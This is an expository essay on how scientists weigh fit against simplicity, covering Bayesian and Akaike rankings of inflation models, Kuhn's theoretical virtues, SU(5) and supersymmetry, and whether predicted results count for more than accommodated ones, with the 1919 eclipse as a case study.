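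Forster and Sober noticed a loophole in their own account, now known to philosophers as the sub-family problem. After fitting an adjustable theory to the data, someone can present the result as a new theory with no adjustable parameters. The theory that Mercury's extra motion is exactly 41.6 arcseconds a century fits Poor's measurement perfectly and incurs no penalty, so it beats general relativity by either method. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* (2022) proposes weighing fit against simplicity only among models that scientists had some reason to consider apart from the current data, which seems right. A Bayesian could reach the same conclusion by giving the 41.6 theory a tiny prior probability, since there was no more reason to propose 41.6 than 37.2 or 55.9.

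Either way, the formula relies on outside knowledge. *The Material Theory of Induction*, a book on scientific inference, goes further and argues that there is no universal principle of parsimony, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the particular case. With the falling weight, for example, physicists ignore sixth-degree laws largely because they already know that gravity hardly changes over a short drop.

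### Ranking models of cosmic inflation

Cosmologists have compared theories in this way on a large scale. Most of them think that the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of its first second, during a period called inflation. In the simplest versions, a single field drives the expansion, and theorists are free to choose its potential, the curve that gives the field's energy at each strength. They have proposed many potentials, each of which leads to slightly different patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, which the Planck satellite mapped.

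*Encyclopædia Inflationaris* catalogued these proposals in 2013. *The Best Inflationary Models After Planck* (Martin, Ringeval and colleagues, 2013) then computed the marginal likelihood of 193 models from the satellite's first data. It counted a model as ruled out if the odds against it, compared with the best model, were at least about 150 to 1, which eliminated 34% of the models. Another 26% were within about 3 to 1 of the best, too close to separate. *The Observational Status of Cosmic Inflation after Planck* (2015) reports weak evidence against another 21% and moderate evidence against 17%. When Martin and colleagues also preferred, among near-equals, the models with fewer parameters that the data could measure, only 9% remained, all with potentials that flatten into a plateau.

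*Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (Martin, Ringeval and Vennin, 2024) is the latest full ranking of inflation models. It drops 19 of the old models and adds 113, for a total of 287. More than 40% are now strongly disfavoured, and about 20%, or nearly sixty models, are still tied for best. Theorists proposed many of the new models after seeing Planck's first results, so they could have designed them to fit, but many do no better than much older, simple models. Martin and colleagues attribute this partly to the new models' extra parameters, which reduce the marginal likelihood, and partly to theorists' neglect of reheating, the period just after inflation, which also affects the predictions.

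A theory can fit the data better than its rival and still rank below it. *Constraining primordial oscillations and inflationary particle production* (2026) tested models that add regular ripples to the standard pattern. These models fit the data more closely than the standard model of cosmology, but the marginal likelihoods favoured the standard model by between 13 and 47 to 1.

Critics of inflation say that theorists can always adapt it to new data, so no observation could refute it. Martin and colleagues answer that this confuses a framework with the models built within it. They point out that experiments can refute any particular quantum field theory, though not quantum field theory as such. Their ranking supports this point for individual models of inflation, but it can't settle the critics' larger complaint because all 287 candidates are models of inflation.

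More recent data have cast some doubt on one of the favourites, the Starobinsky model, which has a plateau. The test is the spectral index, which describes how the strength of the early ripples in the universe varies with their size. The model implies a value between about 0.960 and 0.967, and Planck's 2018 data gave 0.9657 ± 0.0040, in excellent agreement. Two teams then combined Planck's data with newer measurements from ground-based telescopes and from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies, and got 0.9752 ± 0.0030 and 0.9728 ± 0.0027. *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO data* (Tarun, Modak and Schäfer, 2026) puts the disagreement with the model at about 2 sigma. But the measurements of the microwave background agree with one another and combine to give 0.9684 ± 0.0030. The higher values appear when cosmologists add the DESI data, which conflict with the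 microwave background over how much matter the universe contains. *BaBy Cosmic Tension* (Ringeval, 2025), an analysis of related data, leaves DESI and one of the newer telescopes out of its main data set because of such conflicts.

Theorists began revisiting their models before the disagreement had been explained. *Beyond the Starobinsky model after ACT* (2025) cites around ten papers that reconsider models of this kind in light of the new value. Two of them claim in their titles that their versions "can explain the ACT data" or "can explain the ACT results" (ACT is one of the telescopes). Removing a 2-sigma disagreement can raise a model's likelihood by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence so far therefore still favours the original model if the new parameter removes the disagreement over less than about a seventh of its possible range.

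### Priors, parameters and missing theories

That last calculation depends on how wide the possible range is, and theories often don't specify it. If a parameter's possible values are all equally likely, doubling the range roughly halves the marginal likelihood, provided the data already confine the parameter to a small part of that range. A tenfold change of range, which is easy to justify when nobody knows a parameter's order of magnitude, can move the evidence against a model most of the way from "moderate" to "strong", although Martin and colleagues considered the effect of the range fairly mild in 2013 because their scale for evidence is logarithmic.

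In an extreme case, *Beyond ΛCDM* (2026) compares three modified theories of gravity with the standard model of cosmology. When the comparison includes data on how galaxies cluster, the best fits of the three theories are practically identical to the standard model's, yet the odds against them range from about 500,000 to over a million to one. Each theory has an extra parameter, which the data force to the value at which the theory becomes the standard model. The rest of the parameter's allowed range fits the data poorly. The odds therefore depend on how wide a range the researchers allowed, and a range a thousand times narrower would have made them about a thousand times smaller. These data give no reason to adopt the new theories, but the million-to-one odds don't measure the strength of the evidence that the theories are false.

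The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of range. Suppose an astronomer knows only that an unseen planet's mass is between 0.001 and 1 times the Earth's. If every mass is equally likely, the planet has a 90% chance of being more than 0.1 times the Earth's mass. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is one in three. Either assumption could reasonably represent not knowing the mass, but they give the planet theory different marginal likelihoods. This is why Martin and colleagues count the same potential with two different sets of priors as two models.

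Akaike's criterion avoids priors, but it requires a count of parameters, which depends on how somebody writes the theory down. The simplest model of the 750 GeV bump had four adjustable quantities, but they affected the rate of decay only through a single combination, so the model effectively had one parameter for fitting that rate. The count can also understate a theory's flexibility. The curve y = sin(ωx) has just one adjustable number, ω, but for almost any choice of measuring points, a large enough ω will bring the curve arbitrarily close to any set of values between −1 and 1. By Akaike's count it is still simpler than a straight line, which has two parameters. Bayesian calculations handle both cases better. They do not penalise a parameter that the data cannot constrain, and they penalise the sine curve heavily because only a minute fraction of the values of ω fit.

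Neither method can score a theory that nobody has proposed. Martin and colleagues turn marginal likelihoods into probabilities by dividing each model's marginal likelihood by the total for all the models on the list. They acknowledged in 2013 that this assumes the list is reasonably complete, with no better model still undiscovered. An astronomer who had done the same in 1900 for Vulcan, rings of matter, a flattened Sun and a small change to Newton's law would have divided all the probability among those four and given none to general relativity, which nobody had yet proposed.

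## Which features do scientists look for in a theory, and do they point to the truth?

Scientists usually judge a theory by general features, such as how simple it is and how much it explains. They seldom calculate its marginal likelihood, and for many theories nobody could, because the theory doesn't give the data a definite probability. Philosophers call the general features theoretical virtues. They agree fairly well about what the virtues are, but not about whether a theory that has them is more likely to be true.

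### Kuhn's five criteria

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known list of the features scientists look for in a theory in his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. An accurate theory agrees with existing experiments and observations. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related subjects. A theory with broad scope explains far more than the facts its author designed it for, and a simple one brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. A fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

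Kuhn thought that scientists were right to use these criteria, but that the criteria often fail to settle a choice between theories because each is imprecise and they can conflict. His main example was the choice between Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and planets circle a stationary Earth, and Copernicus's system, published in 1543, in which the Earth and planets circle the Sun.

Accuracy did not settle the choice between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's was no more accurate until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, rates it slightly more accurate because Copernicus had newer observations, but thinks Ptolemy's followers could have caught up by adjusting their own system. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a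 stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and why clouds drift slowly. Which system was simpler depended on the task. Calculating a planet's position on a given date took about as much work in either. But to explain only the broad pattern, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. This impressed Kepler and Galileo, although most astronomers spent their time calculating positions.

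Even accuracy, which Kuhn considered the most nearly decisive criterion, can be ambiguous. Eighteenth-century chemists who explained burning by oxygen could account for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. Their rivals, who thought burning things released a substance called phlogiston, had barely tried to. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which facts mattered more.

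Scientists can't always choose a theory by counting the criteria that favor it. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no theory wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a few conditions that each look reasonable. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes how the philosopher Samir Okasha applied this theorem to Kuhn's criteria and concluded that they can't determine a choice at all. The theorem assumes that scientists know only the order of the theories on each criterion. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the problem remains even if they know how much more accurate one theory is than another. One way to avoid this result is to compare differences across criteria as well,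 for example by judging whether a gain in accuracy outweighs a loss of simplicity. Another is to let accuracy overrule every other criterion, which Arrow's conditions forbid.

Scientists and philosophers seem to agree about which criteria matter most. Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers, and the three groups ranked the virtues in very similar orders. This makes the choice of a theory less arbitrary than Kuhn's critics feared, but the criteria are still imprecise. Two chemists can both put accuracy first and still disagree about which facts a theory of burning most needs to explain.

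### Longer lists, and explanations that are hard to vary

Other philosophers have extended Kuhn's list. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, sorts twelve virtues into four classes:

| Class | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Evidential | Accuracy; causal adequacy (the proposed causes could plausibly produce the effects); explanatory depth (for example, covering what would happen if conditions were different) |
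| Coherential | Internal consistency; internal coherence (no parts tacked on to solve isolated problems); fit with other well-supported beliefs |
| Aesthetic | Beauty; simplicity (explaining the same facts with less theory); unification (explaining more kinds of fact with the same amount of theory) |
| Diachronic, which take time to show | Durability (surviving tests); fruitfulness; applicability (helping people to control things, as in technology) |

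Accuracy and causal adequacy are worth separating because a theory can have one without the other. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move explained why their coastlines and fossils match, but for decades geologists objected that he had no plausible force to move them. According to Keas, most geologists accepted the updated theory in the late 1960s because of new magnetic evidence, much of it from the sea floor, even though the theory still lacked a cause. The proposed planet Vulcan, by contrast, offered a believable cause but had no good observations to support it.

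The physicist David Deutsch proposes a single test for a good explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It must be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in another god with another reason for making the world cold, and the myth would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. The tilt also implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and nobody could drop that consequence while keeping the rest.

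By this standard Vulcan was a poor explanation, since Le Verrier could tilt its proposed orbit after a failed search and still account for Mercury. Deutsch's test resembles the statistical penalty for adjustable parameters, but people can also apply it to theories without equations. However, there is no agreed way to measure how hard a theory is to vary, and a theory may seem hard to vary only because nobody has made a serious attempt.

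### What scientists write

In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched JSTOR, a digital library of journals and books, in December 2019 to find out how often scientists appeal to the virtues. The search covered nine subjects, ranging in size from chemistry, with 761 publications, to the biological sciences, with 1.3 million. Mizrahi chose words for each of Kuhn's five criteria, such as "simple", "elegant" and "parsimony" for simplicity, and added words for testability and for ad hoc theories. Mizrahi then counted the publications in which one of these words appeared within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model", and divided each count by the number of publications in that subject that used any of those last three words.

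The table gives the most frequently mentioned virtue in four of the subjects:

| Subject | Near "theory" | Near "hypothesis" | Near "model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Simplicity, 19% | Simplicity, 7% | Simplicity, 26% |
| Astronomy | Simplicity, 6% | Consistency, 6% | Accuracy, 23% |
| Biological sciences | Simplicity, 3% | Consistency, 9% | Simplicity and accuracy, 12% each |
| Psychology | Consistency, 6% | Consistency, 11% | Accuracy, 11% |

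Mizrahi found these rates lower than one might expect if the virtues guide scientists' choices, and was surprised by how rarely scientists mentioned fruitfulness. But Mizrahi notes that scientists may value a virtue without writing about it, and that they may have less reason to mention virtues when reporting experiments than when proposing theories.

A bigger problem with the method is that many of the matches probably have little to do with choosing theories. A search for "consistent" near "hypothesis" will find every paper that reports results consistent with its hypothesis. In those papers the word means that the data fit, whereas Kuhn meant that a theory agrees with itself and with other accepted theories. Similarly, "fit" near "model" will find routine curve-fitting, and the words for fruitfulness include "fertility", which sociologists mostly use about births. The study therefore gives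 a rough picture of scientists' vocabulary but is weak evidence about how they choose theories.

### The case that virtues indicate truth

Some philosophers, most famously Bas van Fraassen, hold that virtues such as simplicity make a theory convenient to use but give no reason to believe it. Schindler argued the opposite in a 2018 book, which Nyrup summarises and criticises in a review, *Theoretical Virtues in Science*. Schindler collected cases in which scientists accepted a theory for its virtues despite some evidence against it, and turned out to be right. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick kept their double-helix model of DNA although some experimental results seemed to contradict it. Schindler reasons that science is our best example of rational inquiry, so virtues probably are grounds for belief if scientists often treat them that way.

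Schindler also argues that, because scientists weigh the virtues differently, a theory's truth would explain why many of them still accept it. Suppose a theory starts with a one in a thousand chance of being true, and each scientist is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If their judgements are independent, ten acceptances raise its probability to about 50%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%.

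Nyrup doubts that the judgements are independent, because all these scientists are looking at much the same features of the theory, even if they weigh them differently. A thousand people with slightly different barometers can't forecast the weather with near certainty if air pressure is only a moderately good guide to it. Nyrup also asks why Watson and Crick's judgement should count for more than that of Rosalind Franklin, who took some of her own results as clear evidence against a helix.

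To learn how reliable the virtues are, someone would also have to count the theories that had them but failed, such as the hypothesis that the planet Vulcan existed, which was simple and agreed with accepted physics.

### Where the virtues get their force

Norton takes a middle position, arguing that a virtue can indicate truth in a particular field because of facts about that field. The argument starts from a weakness in the idea that a theory gains support whenever its consequences prove true. Suppose a hypothesis joins a true claim in astronomy to an unrelated claim in economics. Observing the stars can confirm the astronomical claim, but it doesn't support the economic one. Evidence for one part of a theory supports another only if something connects them, and Norton thinks virtues such as simplicity matter when they show such a connection.

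Seen from the Earth, every planet's motion includes a wobble tied to the Earth's year. In Ptolemy's system these wobbles matched by coincidence, but in Copernicus's they all arose because astronomers were watching from a moving Earth. An astronomer could therefore work out the Earth's motion from one planet and check it against the others. Much of what people admired as the simplicity of Copernicus's system was this extra agreement with the evidence.

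If Norton is right, a virtue that works well in one field may mislead in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that physicists demand simplicity in their principles before taking them seriously. It also quotes Crick, who had come to think Ockham's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". Norton also objects to Kuhn calling the criteria "values", because people can choose their values but can't choose which criteria lead to true theories.

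Scientists can justify one kind of simplicity without special facts about their field. If a cause a fully explains the data by itself, adding a second cause b can only lower the theory's probability, just as adding detail to a story makes the story less probable. This supports leaving b out of the theory, but scientists need evidence about b to conclude that it is absent, because P(a and not b) may well be smaller than P(a and b).

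A related mistake is to believe a theory because it would explain so much if it were true. Many philosophers think scientists infer whichever theory would best explain the evidence, and treat the virtues as signs of a good explanation. Elliott, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, argues that having the virtues and explaining the evidence well are different standards. In 1973 Uri Geller, who claimed to have paranormal powers, failed to show any on television after a magician had advised the programme on how to prevent cheating. Perhaps he had no powers, or he had them but was having an off night. The second story is a transparent excuse, but if it were true, it would explain his failure as well as the first. Elliott concludes that people should judge a theory by the virtues, which count against the excuse, and not by how much understanding it would give if true.

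Even if virtues do indicate truth, they may seldom settle a dispute between serious theories. In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki points out that a theory rarely becomes a serious contender without several of them. Scientists can use the virtues to dismiss a conspiracy theory, but the remaining rivals usually have virtues too, often different ones.

### Two elegant theories in particle physics

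In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are aspects of a single force. The Standard Model describes them with three separate mathematical symmetries, which Georgi and Glashow replaced with one larger symmetry, SU(5). This also explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's, which the Standard Model leaves as a coincidence.

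SU(5) puts the electron, the neutrino and three versions of the down antiquark into one family, and requires their electric charges to add up to zero. If the electron's charge is −1, the neutrino's is 0 and each antiquark's is q, then:

3q − 1 + 0 = 0, so q = 1/3

The down quark therefore has a charge of −1/3. The up quark's charge is one unit higher, at +2/3. A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark, so its charge is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = +1.

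Placing quarks and electrons in one family also means that one can turn into the other, so protons should occasionally decay. The proton's average lifetime grows as the fourth power of the mass of the particles that cause the decay. If theorists could make those particles ten times heavier, protons would last 10,000 times longer. But in the simplest version of SU(5), the measured strengths of the three forces fix that mass, and theorists calculated a lifetime of roughly 10²⁹ to 10³¹ years. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so even with a lifetime of 10³¹ years, about thirty should decay each year.

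Physicists built large underground tanks of water to look for the flashes of light from such decays. In 1983 a detector in an Ohio salt mine showed that the lifetime for the expected kind of decay was at least 6.5 × 10³¹ years, which ruled out the simplest version. By 2020 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan had raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. The original form of SU(5) was simple, unified a great deal and was hard to vary, but it was wrong. Larger unified theories allow longer lifetimes and may still be right, though they lack some of the simplicity that made SU(5) attractive.

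Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, has lasted longer because it is much easier to adjust. It attracted physicists because the partners could keep the Higgs boson's mass from being driven far above its observed value, and the lightest of them could make up dark matter. The partners would also make the strengths of the three forces meet almost exactly at very high energy, which does not happen in the simplest SU(5) theory.

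The central idea of supersymmetry is simple, but the theory physicists test is complicated. If the symmetry were exact, each known particle would have a partner of the same mass, and physicists would have found the partners long ago. The symmetry must therefore be imperfect, and describing the imperfection in general terms adds about a hundred adjustable parameters to even the minimal version of the theory. Many theorists expected partners light enough for the Large Hadron Collider to produce, because heavier ones would do less to keep the Higgs mass small.

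The collider's experiments had found no partners by late 2026. In commonly tested models, they had ruled out partners of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong force, up to masses above 2,000 GeV, more than sixteen times that of the Higgs boson. The limits on some other partners are much weaker. Supersymmetry could still be true with heavier partners, or with lighter ones that are hard to detect. But each failed search has eliminated some of the masses that theorists had thought most likely, so the idea is less probable than before the collider started, though just as elegant.

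### Reasons to work on a theory

These failures count against treating elegance as strong evidence, but they don't show that physicists were wrong to look. Georgi and Glashow wrote that their hypotheses might be wrong, but that the scheme's uniqueness and simplicity were "reasons enough that it be taken seriously". The search for proton decay showed that the scheme did deserve attention, because it tested a definite prediction and either result would have taught physicists something important.

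Duerr and Fischer base their account of pursuit on this weaker reading of the virtues. Unification and fruitfulness suggest that a theory would be valuable if it succeeded, while simplicity and testability make it easier to work with and check. A theory doesn't need to have these virtues when scientists start pursuing it, as long as they have reason to expect that more work will bring them out. Acceptance, however, depends on virtues the theory already has, chiefly agreement with the evidence. Philosophers still dispute whether simplicity should count towards acceptance at all.

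Copernicus's system fits this account well. Its simplicity was a modest reason to believe it in 1543, when it was hardly more accurate than Ptolemy's and contradicted accepted physics. But its simplicity helped persuade Kepler to work on it, and his work made it much more accurate. Kuhn thought Copernicus's work might have been forgotten if nobody had found such reasons to choose a Sun-centred system.

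A reason to pursue a theory can also weaken as results come in. In the 1990s, physicists could look for supersymmetry with a collider they also wanted for finding the Higgs boson, so the search added comparatively little cost. Looking for much heavier partner particles would take a larger and far more expensive machine, and physicists now have less theoretical reason to expect that it could detect them.

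## Does predicting a result count for more than explaining a known one?

Scientists accept a theory mainly because it agrees with the evidence, which they may have had before the theory or gathered afterwards. General relativity agreed with both kinds. In 1915 Einstein showed that it explained Mercury's extra motion, which astronomers had known about since 1859. In 1919 British astronomers made the first measurement of how far the Sun bends starlight, and their result supported a figure Einstein had already published. Many people feel the 1919 success should count for more, because Einstein could not have adjusted his theory to fit a measurement nobody had made. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1840s.

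### Risky predictions

The 1919 result deeply impressed the philosopher Karl Popper. As a young man in Vienna, he had noticed that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could explain any event once it had happened. Einstein's theory was different because the measurement could have refuted it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. He also held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. He thought scientists could tentatively accept a theory that passed such tests until it failed one, but that passing them did not make the theory probable.

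Precise predictions are riskier than vague ones. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* gives an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared two forecasts for Turin. One is for rain on three days next month, and the other is for rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month contains 4,060 sets of three days, so the second forecast would be far more impressive if it came true. But someone who has seen the records can be just as precise about last month's rain without taking any risk.

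Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas around 1970, applied the demand for new predictions to a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a hard core of central claims and change other assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if these changes predict new and unexpected facts, some of which observers then confirm. It is degenerating if the changes only patch old failures. Proposing Neptune to protect Newton's law of gravity led to a discovery, whereas proposing Vulcan only patched a failure. But a degenerating programme can recover, so astronomers in 1877 could not have used Lakatos's standard to decide when to stop looking for Vulcan.

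### Why the date seems irrelevant

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. The economist John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921, calling the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that somebody who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other reasons to believe it, and that people mistake the support from those reasons for support from the prediction. In his view, a guess made without such reasons gains no extra support from coming before the data.

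Bayes' theorem seems to support Mill and Keynes. The likelihood of a theory depends on what the theory implies and what the data are. When Jefferys and Berger calculated the likelihood of Einstein's theory from Mercury's orbit, they did not need to know whether astronomers had measured the orbit before or after 1915.

Taken literally, the theorem even implies that old data cannot support a theory at all. A scientist who already knows the data gives them a probability of 1. If the theory implies the data, then:

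P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data) = P(theory) × 1 / 1 = P(theory)

Mercury's orbit clearly supported general relativity, even though the orbit was already known when Einstein proposed the theory. To account for such cases, the philosopher Colin Howson uses the probabilities that the scientist would have had without knowing the data. On this approach, old data can support a theory exactly as much as new data would.

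In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) points out a gap in this argument. Bayes' theorem requires people to take all their evidence into account, including both the data and the fact that somebody predicted them.

### What a successful prediction reveals

Maher imagines a subject who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin and writes down the results, which look random. The subject then guesses that the next toss will be heads. Most people would give that guess about an even chance. A second subject writes down 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would now be almost certain that the last toss will be heads, even though the two lists are identical and match the same 99 tosses.

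The second subject's 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable way to foresee coin tosses. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if an observer starts by giving the subject only one chance in a trillion of having a reliable method, the odds after 99 successes are about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one, and a reliable method will probably be right about the last toss too. The first subject's list was certain to match the 99 tosses, so the match is no evidence that the subject can foresee the next one.

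Maher finds the same reasoning in the history of chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements in a table and used gaps in the pattern to predict the properties of three unknown ones. Chemists were sceptical of such patterns. When John Newlands had presented one five years earlier, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. But after the discovery of gallium and then scandium, which matched two of Mendeleev's descriptions, chemists began to expect the third element, germanium. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the 62 that already fitted his table, so Maher concludes that the successes impressed chemists because they showed that Mendeleev's method worked. Other philosophers and historians dispute how much the predictions mattered to chemists at the time.

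Maher's argument applies only when people are unsure how reliable a method is. The number of people making predictions also matters. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that at least one will get all ten right. If the 750 GeV particle had existed, some of the hundreds of models might likewise have predicted its other properties by luck.

Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example. If the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, people trust both subjects about equally on the 100th, because they can see the pattern. Lange thinks a successful prediction matters when it is the only sign that the parts of a theory belong together.

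Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more practical reason to value prediction, which is that it provides evidence against overfitting. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the data, whereas Annie may have. But scientists who can examine both theories and calculate their scores on Akaike's criterion no longer need to know which data each theory was built from. Hitchcock and Sober therefore think accommodation is flawed only when scientists don't guard against overfitting.

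For many theories, nobody can calculate such a score, so a record of successful predictions is a useful substitute. A close fit to known data doesn't prove overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses machine-learning models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases well. Researchers have to test such models on new cases to find out that they predict well.

### Whether the theory needed the data

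The philosopher John Worrall holds that neither the date nor the scientist's state of mind matters. What matters is whether the scientist needed the data to set one of the theory's adjustable quantities. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can find it by shining the light through two narrow slits, which produces a row of bright bands on a screen:

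wavelength = distance between slits × spacing of bands / distance to screen

If the slits in a two-slit experiment are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 metre away and the bands of light are 1.18 mm apart, the wave theory gives a wavelength of about 0.00059 mm. The spacing of the bands is good evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional support. The spacing is no evidence that light is a wave, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. Given the measured wavelength, the theory also implies what pattern a single slit should produce. If that pattern appears, it supports the wave theory itself.

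Worrall applies the distinction to creationists who say that God made the rocks with fossils already in them. The fossils favour this version of creationism over others, but they give no support to creationism in general. Similarly, Le Verrier used the positions of Uranus to work out where Neptune must be if Newton's law was right, but those positions added no support for the law.

Worrall's and Maher's accounts seem suited to different situations, though Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) that Maher's is best understood as a less well-formulated version of his own. Worrall's test works when people can see how a theory leads to a result, whereas Maher's is useful when they can't, as with someone who predicts coin tosses correctly but won't explain how.

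Mayo (1996) argues in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* that data used to build a hypothesis can sometimes also test it. If a teacher calculates from her students' test scores that their average is 1121, the scores are the best possible evidence for that hypothesis, even though she built it entirely from them. Similarly, if 45% of a random sample approve of the president, a pollster infers that between 42% and 48% of the population do, and this method gives a correct range about 95% of the time.

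For Mayo, evidence must test a theory severely, but it need not be new. A test is severe only if the theory would probably have failed it if the theory were false. A pollster who calculates a margin of error from a sample always gets a range that fits the sample, but that range seldom misses the true value. Le Verrier's changes to the orbit of Vulcan, the planet he proposed to explain Mercury's motion, did not severely test whether Vulcan existed, because he could have found an orbit to fit the failed searches either way.

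### The eclipse of 1919

The eclipse measurements were a new test of Einstein's theory, but the astronomers also had to use the data in the ways that Worrall and Mayo disagree about. According to Einstein, light that grazes the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's law gives half as much, 0.87, if gravity acts on light at all. Stars close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so one team photographed the eclipse of 29 May from Sobral in Brazil and another from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. They compared the stars' positions with those in photographs of the same stars at night.

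The expected shifts were only about 0.015 mm on the photographic plates. A slight change in focus or in the alignment of two plates could produce a shift as large, so the astronomers had to estimate these effects from the same photographs as the bending. They used only plates with enough stars to estimate all six unknown quantities. Mayo gives these results, with their standard errors:

| Telescope | Bending at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Distance above Newton's 0.87 |
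|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 6.2 standard errors |
| Príncipe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 1.6 standard errors |

If Newton's figure were right, a result as high as Príncipe's would occur about one time in 20, but one as high as Sobral's would almost never occur.

A second telescope at Sobral gave a value close to Newton's, which the astronomers discarded, saying that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror and changed the focus. This looks like the kind of excuse that Popper warned against, and the historians John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that there was no decisive reason to reject these plates and keep those from Príncipe. Mayo replies that the change of focus made it impossible to calculate a usable margin of error. The best defence of the decision is probably a note the astronomers made when they developed the plates on 30 May, in which they recorded the change of focus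 and doubted that the plates would be of much use. They did not take the comparison photographs until July, so they could not yet have known which theory the plates would favour.

Many physicists accepted that starlight bends but looked for another cause. Alexander Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, and Arthur Eddington, who had led the Príncipe team, answered that the temperature had not fallen nearly enough. H. F. Newall suggested that gas around the Sun had acted as a lens. Frederick Lindemann replied that so much gas would have shone far more brightly and burned up passing comets. Oliver Lodge had promised before the eclipse that he would explain any bending by the properties of the ether, a substance that many physicists thought filled space. Preparing his explanation early did not help him, because he needed a different value of the same constant for each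 effect.

### What physicists made of the two results

In *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (1999), the historian of science Stephen Brush examined whether physicists gave Einstein extra credit for predicting the bending of light. In the first two or three years after the 1919 eclipse, most who published an opinion treated light bending and Mercury's orbit as equally strong evidence. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to consider Mercury's orbit stronger evidence. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave extra weight to results that Einstein had predicted. The astronomer Donald Menzel did the same in 1929.

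Physicists had good reasons to consider Mercury's orbit stronger evidence for Einstein's theory than light bending. The measurements were more accurate, and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. Theorists had also spent decades trying to explain Mercury's motion with Newton's law and had found nothing convincing. Light bending was a new effect, and somebody might soon have found another explanation for it. It took about ten years before Einstein's supporters could plausibly say that nobody had. Mayo sees this as support for her view, since many rival explanations of Mercury's orbit had already failed.

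Physicists did not always favour new results in earlier cases either. In 1819 a committee of the French Academy of Sciences awarded a prize to Augustin Fresnel for his wave theory of light. The theory implied that a small disc should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow, a surprising result that an experiment confirmed. The theory also matched 125 measurements of the already known bands beside the shadow of a straight edge, 115 of them to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Worrall thinks the committee gave more weight to the straight-edge measurements, but the philosopher Ronald Giere thinks it gave more to the spot.

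Brush's study is good evidence that physicists did not treat the date of a result as important in itself. It's weaker evidence about how much each result persuaded them, because few recorded their reasons. Brush tabulated ten studies of how scientists in nine countries received relativity, which give reasons for only 26 of 137 supporters. Three of the studies mention light bending as a general reason for accepting the theory, while Mercury's orbit appears only as a reason for two individual scientists. The eclipse observations made scientists take relativity seriously, so they gave scientists a strong reason to pursue the theory, even if they were not the best reason to accept it.

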